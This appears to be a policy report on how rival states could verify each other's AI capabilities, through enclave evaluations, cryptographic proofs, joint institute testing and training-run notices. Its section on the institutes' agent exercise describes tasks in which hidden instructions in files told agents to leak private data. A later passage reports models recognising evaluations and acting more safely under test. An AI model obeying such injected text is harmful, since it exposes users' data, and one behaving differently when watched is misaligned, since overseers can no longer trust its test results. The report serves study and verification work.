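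Even the highest possible score was uncertain on some tests. One test contains 898 real flaws, but its makers estimated that only 60 to 70 per cent allow the kind of attack it demands. Epoch AI treated 65 per cent as a perfect score and found that the exact figure hardly affected its results. Its index also used many scores from the developers' own reports, so a government that distrusted those companies would have to discount part of it.

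Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Every available test of that skill alone was too easy for the best models, so its analysts counted the serious flaws recorded for 21 large organisations. The count was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to organisations securing their software, and earlier models might have found the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data that its maintainers had already examined with other AI tools.

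Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably did better by raising fewer false alarms and judging more accurately which flaws were serious. A foreign government with the same evidence could be confident about the exploits but would have to guess about the rest. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by testing the old and new models on the same software with the same budget, and a briefing could include the result.

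### Measuring practical help

Tests of a model working alone do not show what a person could do with its help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety filters were off.

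Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it (p = 0.059). When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success slightly less likely or more than twice as likely.

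Written tests had suggested that AI would help much more, since leading models were outscoring experts on questions about planning experiments and solving laboratory problems. But experts wrote many of those questions, and a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. Forty per cent of the people with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. How much capability a test elicits therefore depends on the user as well as the tester, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

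The trial was also too small for such hard tasks. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Fewer did, and the researchers calculated that this left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A government could truthfully tell a rival that such a trial had found no significant help from its AI, and the rival would still not know whether the AI helped.

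Few governments would pay for such a trial for every new model. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, more than 22,000 hours of paid time in a working laboratory in total. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new model before the trial ended, and the results came out six months later.

### Sealed hardware

A rival that wants better evidence than the owner's word needs the model to be tested, but the owner and the tester both have secrets to protect. The owner will not hand over the model's parameters, or weights, because anyone who has them can run the model. The tester does not want to reveal the test questions, because the owner could train the model on them. Between governments, the questions might also reveal what the tester fears or already knows. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing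 methods did too little to protect the tester.

One solution is an enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory, so that even the company running the machine cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test that works roughly as follows:

1. One side rents the machine and starts it with software that both sides have agreed on. The only extra power this side has is to switch the machine off.
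2. Each side asks the machine for a fingerprint of its software. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and each side checks that it matches the software it expected.
3. The owner sends the weights and the tester sends the questions, both in encrypted form.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. It may hide parts of its own code if the machine confirms that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
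5. Once both sides approve, the machine runs the test, sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a company's own secret model. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial that used only a public model and public questions. In the new test, AVERI, an American nonprofit, questioned Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers, using questions from a reserve that no model had been exposed to. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. Google has not published the model's size, but the model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 40 billion parameters at two bytes each.

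AVERI had to trust Google more than the design intends. Google owned the model and the cloud, and a Google service checked the chip's signature. Part of Gemini's code was too difficult to rewrite with approved functions, so AVERI, as a cooperative tester, accepted code that nobody outside Google could inspect. An intelligence service testing a rival's model could not make that compromise.

Sealing the machine no longer slows it much if the software is set up well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a model with 229 billion parameters on newer Nvidia chips. It was about 1.5 per cent slower on four sealed chips than on four ordinary ones, and about 3 per cent slower on eight. Poor software settings increased the slowdown to between 30 and 40 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether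 the seal can withstand an attack. Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need clusters of sealed machines, which they have not yet tried.

A year earlier the cost was far higher. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) sealed a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors and paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the cost on an unsealed graphics chip. They also had to compress the model to fit, so the sealed test measured a weaker model than the original. The compressed model's accuracy on a general knowledge test was 51.4 per cent, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full version on the graphics chip.

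The harder problem for rival states is trusting the chip's manufacturer. If it leaks or misuses its keys, someone could forge the signature the scheme depends on. Trask and colleagues consider the scheme safe as long as the manufacturer and the cloud company do not conspire, but a government might be able to compel both to do so. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so Chinese officials would have little reason to trust a test of an American model on their chips.

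Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makes of chip, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes the result more credible but the secrets less safe, because a single compromised chip is enough to leak the model. In a test between the United States and China, the model's owner would have to load its weights onto a chip that the other country had designed.

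### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof can show which weights produced an answer without relying on anyone's chip. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights that would no longer match if the weights changed. The rival then sends a question, and the owner runs the model and returns the answer with a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it. The rival can check the proof quickly, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

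This method hides the model but not the questions, because the owner needs to see each question to run the model on it. The rival can withhold its questions until the owner has committed to a set of weights, which prevents the owner from training that model on them. The owner then knows the questions, so the rival needs new ones for the next model.

Such proofs are still very slow. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that proving a computation typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as doing it. One existing system needs about 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving the answers to a hundred short questions would take about 25 hours, and proving the multimillion-token attempts that reveal a model's full ability would be impractical. The short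 tests that are easiest to prove are therefore the most likely to understate a model's ability.

Researchers are extending the method to larger models. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, adapted it to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, by splitting the calculation into small pieces and merging their proofs into one. Wang first had to convert all the model's numbers to integers, so the proof applies to the converted version, not the original. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many computers can share the work. Its proofs take up about 7 kilobytes per layer for layers up to 768 numbers wide, but large models have layers thousands of numbers wide.

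Anchuri and colleagues propose a faster check that takes milliseconds. The owner commits to all the intermediate values in the calculation. The rival picks a random path from the answer back to the question, and the owner reveals the values and weights needed to check each step along it. If each check had a one in ten chance of exposing a fake, 50 independent checks would all miss it about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9^50).

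In experiments, the check always detected when a model had been swapped for one that behaved very differently, and several attempts to forge the values failed. But the researchers have only conjectured that cleverer forgeries would also fail. The check also reveals parts of the model, which makes it more suitable for a company's customers than for a foreign government.

### A neutral tester

Rivals could also give their secrets to a third-party tester. The owner would let the tester use the model at a secure site, the rival would supply questions, and the tester would report only what both had agreed to share. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often make up for technical tools that are not ready. A human tester can change the tools and the budget when a model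 seems to be underperforming, which a fixed program on a sealed machine cannot do.

The tester would know both sides' secrets, which would make it an obvious target for spies. A sealed machine reduces what they could steal. In the Gemini tests, for example, AVERI never saw the model's weights. But its staff did read and grade the answers, and in a test on weapons the answers may be as sensitive as the questions. Both sides would also have to accept the same tester. Nobody has yet tried this with rival governments, and the partners in the Gemini tests wanted each other to succeed.

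### Whether the tested model is the best one

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, distinguishes between correct and complete declarations. Sealed hardware, cryptographic proofs and neutral testers can help show that an AI declaration is correct, meaning that a particular model really got a particular score. None of them can show that it is complete, because an owner can submit a weaker model and hide a better one. The Gemini test did not have to establish completeness, and it used a lightweight model from a series that the novices in the biology trial had been using more than a year earlier.

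A verified score is therefore a lower bound on a state's AI capability. It can help a state prove its strength, but it is much less useful for reassuring a rival that the state has not reached a dangerous level of capability, since a low score may come from weak elicitation or from testing the wrong model. Nuclear monitoring could support both kinds of claim, because seismometers would probably have recorded any larger explosion that a country did not disclose.

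Rivals could narrow the gap by linking the test to the model's later use. In Schnabl and colleagues' scheme, a sealed machine attaches a certificate to each answer, confirming that the tested model produced it. A government could use such certificates to check that a particular service runs the tested model. To rule out a stronger model elsewhere, the government would need to know what the owner's other chips were doing.

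## Joint and outside testing by government institutes

Government institutes have tested AI models together since 2024, but only within a group of ten members that does not include China. The American institute also tests Chinese models without their developers' help, which it can do because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American models, whose weights are secret. Neither country has let the other's institute test a model it has not made public.

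### A network without China

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its experts first met in San Francisco that November, as planned in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the network's *Mission Statement*, they agreed to work towards common technical approaches to research, testing and guidance.

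In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the network's purpose as building internationally recognised ways to measure what advanced AI can do. In July 2026 the network published a good-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

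The network's new name leaves out "safety", which the American institute had already dropped from its own. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, the name on most of its published evaluations. The institute has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In February 2026 CAISI (2026) promised to keep advocating in the network for American interests as well as good measurement.

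China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, alongside the United States, but did not join the intergovernmental statement at the Seoul summit. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI did sign the pledges that companies made there. The American institute tests models from Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai.

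### What the institutes did together

The network has published the results of three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in 2024. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The report on that exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), also compares human graders with an AI model that graded the same answers. The largest exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. The United States did not take part in the language or agent exercises.

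The institutes were studying testing methods, and they did not name the models in the agent exercise. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that scores were not the main interest. No participant had to reveal a secret capability.

Singapore led the half of the agent exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes assembled 158 tasks in English, mostly from public tests, and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. Singapore tested two models on the tasks using simulated tools, and France and South Korea ran their own variations.

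Human graders then marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and two other AI models did the same. One AI grader disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 per cent of attempts, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and both were usually too lenient. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the AI graders classified the request as harmless. Two governments using different graders could therefore report quite different results from the same transcripts.

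The Canadian team found a case in which a better safety score probably reflected weaker ability. On tasks about leaks, the smaller of the two models had a pass rate 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. It also made more errors operating its tools in Farsi, so the team suspected that it was worse at following the hidden instructions in that language. They expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. A state that reported only the pass rate would make this model seem more cautious than it was.

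Britain led the other half of the exercise, which covered hacking. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office gave two openly available models 119 challenges from two public collections, with ten attempts at each. They then varied one setting at a time: the token limit, the tools, the wording of the instructions, and the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is.

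Most of these settings made little difference. The choice of challenges mattered far more. With the standard instructions, the stronger model solved about 68 per cent of one collection and 11 per cent of the other. A higher temperature worsened one model's results but not the other's, although the report's summary of findings names the wrong model. The researchers found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. One challenge gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

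Rival governments would also want to know how far two institutes disagree when each tests the same model in the same way. The agent exercise did not measure this. The three institutes agreed on a common set-up and divided the variations among themselves, and their statistical model had terms for the settings but not for which institute ran the test. A clue comes from CAISI's (2026) evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, in which CAISI acknowledged that its scores on a well-known test of software repair tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It attributed this to differences in instructions, scaffolds and token budgets.

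The exercises also gave some members much more control than others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traced each institute's role through the published records and found that the institutes leading an exercise always ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and scored them by its own method. The records show neither Kenya nor Canada, a much richer country, running a model in any of the exercises. Adan and colleagues could not tell from the documents whether the two countries had chosen these roles.

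This division of labour may be sensible among friendly countries, but it would be a serious weakness between rivals. If China wrote questions for an American model and an American institute ran the model and graded the answers, China would be in Kenya's position without Kenya's reasons to trust the result.

### Access before release

The American and British institutes jointly tested two models before their release in late 2024, according to a list of publications by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. They had access because the developers agreed to it. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later extended such agreements to those three companies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the institute's agreements with developers as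 voluntary and prioritizes risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. A separate national security taskforce includes experts from more than ten government agencies.

A cooperative developer can give testers access that customers don't get. When the American and British institutes compared models' hacking skills in July 2026, they tested American models with safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. A foreign institute with a paid subscription would get only the version with safeguards.

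In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created one in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The details of the framework are not public, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release them.

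Diplomats cannot describe capabilities they do not know about, a difficulty raised in 2023 at Shoker and colleagues' workshop. Early access helps with this, because an American official briefing China could now draw on the government's own tests instead of the companies' marketing. However, a framework tied to release dates would not by itself cover a model its developer never intends to release. Thirty days is also short compared with the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic.

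### Testing a rival's models without its help

President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. CAISI first compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the DeepSeek models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the work a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk, an American news site. CAISI later tested models from Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two other Chinese companies.

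The most informative of these evaluations covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026. The table gives some of the scores.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
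| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

CAISI combined such results with a method from educational testing. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

Researchers find the values of θ and δ that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. CAISI reports ability on a scale where a lead of D points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10^(D/400). GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

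CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, since it performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. DeepSeek selected the tests in its technical report, while CAISI committed to a different set before seeing the results. CAISI's set included PortBench, which it built and keeps private. CAISI's approach better guards against choosing tests that flatter the model, but its estimate still depends on weighting five subjects equally. The model trailed GPT-5.5 by 3 points in mathematics and 39 points in hacking.

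CAISI did reproduce one score from DeepSeek's report, on the GPQA-Diamond test, which it had repeated to check that it was running the model properly.

CAISI may be biased, because its official duties include helping ensure American "dominance" of international standards. But its findings about Chinese models are not all negative. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. In July, CAISI (2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with public weights at its release, and rated it equal in hacking ability to an American model released four months earlier. It also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models.

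Chinese commentators describe the gap differently. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance difference at around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. That percentage cannot be compared directly with a gap measured in months, and CAISI's own table shows how much the percentage can vary with the choice of test.

Others object to the purpose of American assessments. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) introduces a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, which urged the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. The Chinese editors warned readers that the report did not represent objective fact and argued that American hawks cite such threats to lobby for suppressing China. Their complaint would apply to any tester that one rival controls, though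 they were not responding to CAISI. The 72-hour deadline would also be hard to meet, since CAISI took about three weeks to finish its assessment of GLM-5.2.

### What public weights make possible

CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to test its model because anyone can download it. CAISI ran the model on rented chips, chose the settings and did not share its private test questions with DeepSeek. DeepSeek could not watch the tests or substitute a different version. A tester can also remove the safeguards from a model it runs itself.

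In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot AI had released the model as an online service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. A week after the release, the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only a selection of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single test with 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for other models.

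The results were still useful because they showed a large gap. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in those 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A preliminary test like this can identify a large gap, but it would be much less reliable if two countries' capabilities were close.

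To test a closed model, a foreign tester has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them, recognise the tester or alter the service. Internal models have no service to query. The United States therefore learns more from testing Chinese models than China can learn from testing American ones. An agreement to share tests would require more of the United States, which may be one reason for it to prefer the present arrangement.

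China could also reduce American access by publishing less. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published the weights. If Chinese companies decide that a stronger model is too dangerous to publish, CAISI will lose its easiest way of measuring it. Chinese companies may also have internal models that CAISI has never seen.

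A model may notice that it is being tested even when testers control it completely. Chow (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost never recognising evaluations to nearly matching American models at it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Both agents in the network's exercise did something similar at least a few times. This matters most for tests of behaviour, because a model that recognises a test may act more safely than it would in real use.

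### Testing bodies in China

Several Chinese organisations work on AI testing, and the state is building its own capacity. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that, in July 2026, Chinese authorities were creating a national safety benchmark for AI models. The benchmark addresses problems for ordinary users, such as data leaks and false answers, so a rival would learn little from it about a model's capabilities in hacking or weapons.

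Zeng Yi, head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors to the November report came from Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, from state research bodies, and from a few European organisations. They analysed risks using published evaluations, incident records and expert judgement rather than new tests.

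They ranked misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing risks. They thought catastrophic risks, including loss of control, were poorly understood, but recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and set thresholds in advance. They also assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI and found that most were weaker in evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions.

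The report calls for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable evidence, and for coordinated checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments. The American and British institutes could agree with much of this. But the report is not an official statement of the Chinese government, and it leaves out military AI, where rivals most need reassurance.

### A tester that both sides could accept

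Adan and colleagues consider an evaluator independent only if it can choose what to test, publish its findings freely and keep testing as new models appear. These conditions are hard to meet even among allies. The three main candidates for evaluator between the United States and China are a pair of national institutes, the institute of a third country, and an international body.

| Tester | Bias | Leakage | Dependence on the developer |
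|---|---|---|---|
| Paired national institutes | Each has a stake in the result | Lowest, since each model can stay at home | Only the home institute can judge whether it received the full model |
| A third country's institute | Lower, but both powers could put pressure on it | Its staff might learn both sides' secrets | The developer decides which model to send |
| An international body | Staff from both sides could check each other | More people and governments are involved | The same, unless a treaty lets it demand access |

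Pairing government institutes would be the easiest arrangement to set up. CAISI could test an American model, a Chinese institute could test a Chinese one, and each could observe the other's tests or supply some of the questions. Chinese officials would put little trust in CAISI's results because it has a duty to promote American dominance, and American officials would have similar doubts about an institute under the Chinese state. Observers would help only if they could choose some tests on the spot and see the models' raw answers.

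Singapore is the strongest candidate among third countries. It led or helped to lead all three network exercises, and it tested a secret Google model on sealed hardware. Its membership in a network that includes the United States but not China might count against it. Its small size might also count against it, because either power could threaten it over an unwelcome result. To avoid the limited role that Kenya had, Singapore would also have to run the models and score the answers itself.

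An international body could have inspectors from both countries and rules that neither could change alone, but it would take years to negotiate. The network is the closest existing equivalent, though it would have to admit China and begin checking countries' claims, which it has never done. Its exercises have only compared methods.

Sealed hardware could reduce leakage in all three designs, but it could not reduce dependence on the developer. Even CAISI's agreements with American companies require the companies' consent. A government could order its own developers to cooperate, but its rival would then have to trust that government instead of the company.

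American and Chinese institutes could start by each running the same tests on the same open-weight model and publishing their scores. Neither would reveal a secret, and the difference between the scores would show how much of any later disagreement came from the testers. CAISI and DeepSeek have already reported matching results on one science test without planning to. Hacking results would be harder to match because they depend more on the scaffold and budget used in testing. However, the two countries would most need to agree on hacking tests before either trusted a score from a closed model.

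## Advance notice of large training runs and ways to check it

By December 2026, no two rival governments had agreed to notify each other of large training runs. The nearest working examples are domestic laws that require developers to report to a regulator. Governments could easily write and send notices to each other, but the usual trigger, a set number of FLOP, misses many capable models. A rival also has no reliable way to detect a large unannounced run.

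### What a notice would contain

The 1988 launch agreement could be short because a missile launch is over within the hour. A training run may last for months, grow or shrink along the way, and continue from an earlier model, so an agreement to give notice of training runs needs rules for each of these. The table gives one possible design.

| Part of the notice | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The planned total for one model, across every stage of training, exceeds an agreed number of FLOP |
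| Timing | 30 days before the start, or within 48 hours of a decision to enlarge a smaller run past the trigger |
| Contents | Developer, start and end dates within a window, size to the nearest factor of ten, number format, and whether the model is new |
| Recipient | A duty office in the rival government, which hears from the developer's government and not from the company |
| Updates | The actual start, any long delay or large change in size, cancellation, and completion with the final total |

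If the trigger for notice applied to single runs, a developer could split a large run into several small ones and announce none of them. Many chips perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit ones, so two developers could use the same chips for the same time and report operation totals that differ by a factor of two.

Under this design, the notice leaves out the training data, the model's structure and the data centre's address. Developers regard their data and model designs as trade secrets, and an address could help an attacker. But a rival needs the address to know where to look, so a notice it can check has to reveal more than one it takes on trust.

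Companies do most frontier training in both the United States and China, so neither government could promise its rival full notice unless a law or an agreement required companies to tell their own government about their plans.

### How long a run lasts

The length of a run in seconds is

T = C / (N × p × u)

where C is the total number of FLOP, N is the number of chips, p is the number of operations each chip can perform in a second, and u is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. With 20,000 chips, 10^15 operations a second and 40 per cent utilisation, a data centre performs 8 × 10^18 operations a second. It needs 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. Ten times as many chips need about 14 days.

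The table uses the same speed and utilisation, and assumes that each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts.

| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 megawatts | 145 days | 4 years |
| 20,000 | 28 megawatts | 14 days | 145 days |
| 200,000 | 280 megawatts | 35 hours | 14 days |

If a developer with 20,000 chips announced a run of 10^26 FLOP a month after starting it, the rival would still have almost four months' warning before it finished. With 200,000 chips, the run would already be over. The deadline therefore has to be based on the planned start date, which developers may change at short notice. Announcing a window for the start, as states do for missile launches, would allow for short delays.

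The completion message might be more useful to a rival than the first notice, because it would show roughly when staff could begin using the model internally.

### Laws that make developers report

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to requiring advance notice. It told companies to report ongoing or planned training of models above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 if they trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. A separate clause required reports on any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that capacity would contain 100,000 chips of the kind in the table and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

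In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to turn this into a quarterly report covering plans for the next six months, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

| Rule | Trigger | What the developer reports, and when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10^26 FLOP | Current and planned training, on an ongoing basis | Revoked in January 2025 |
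| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | That a model has crossed the threshold or will do so, within two weeks of knowing | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | A public report by the time of release; serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Safety plans; serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

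The EU AI Act contains the only rule in force that resembles a training-run notice. Its computing threshold covers the main training run and the computation used to generate artificial training data and refine the model. Under the Act, developers are expected to know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, because they allocate their chips in advance. But the rule applies only to models that companies put on the European market, so a model for internal use in California or Beijing may never be reported.

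California's law does not require developers to announce a training run. It does require the largest developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so Californian officials may learn about a model the public has never seen. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes a system that relies on companies to disclose their evidence and gives public bodies power to check it. The report lists choices that California still has to work out, including which companies the law should cover.

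AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law. Congress might replace all three. A draft bill by two House members would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July one of them, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

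Under all these laws, developers report to their own regulator, or in Europe to the regulator of a market where they sell. Through these laws, a rival government learns only what companies have to publish. An American official who wanted to forward a company's report to Beijing would need authority to share trade secrets with a foreign state, and would probably send a much shorter version. China has no matching rule to offer in return. Its 2023 regulations require companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, but set no compute threshold.

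### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that some of those models set new performance records. A notice threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have exempted most of that year's releases by one of the world's two or three leading developers.

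Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion about regulation, saying that reliance on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face hack outside the rules, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point when it backed California's law, but since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That belief is hard to test because developers usually keep their total training compute secret.

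The disclosure also showed that outsiders can badly misjudge how much compute a training run used. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forum writer Vladimir Nesov said he had estimated the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but now thinks several of them used less than 10^26. An intelligence agency may have better sources, but one that relied on chip purchases and prices could have made the same mistake.

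Better methods explain why a fixed number loses its meaning. Epoch AI defines a gain in efficiency as a reduction in the computation needed to reach a given capability. If methods improve g-fold each year, a model that first took C FLOP will take

C / g^t

after t years. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that g is about 6. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three lower estimates, all between about 3 and 4. The table shows how much computation would later match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

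| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
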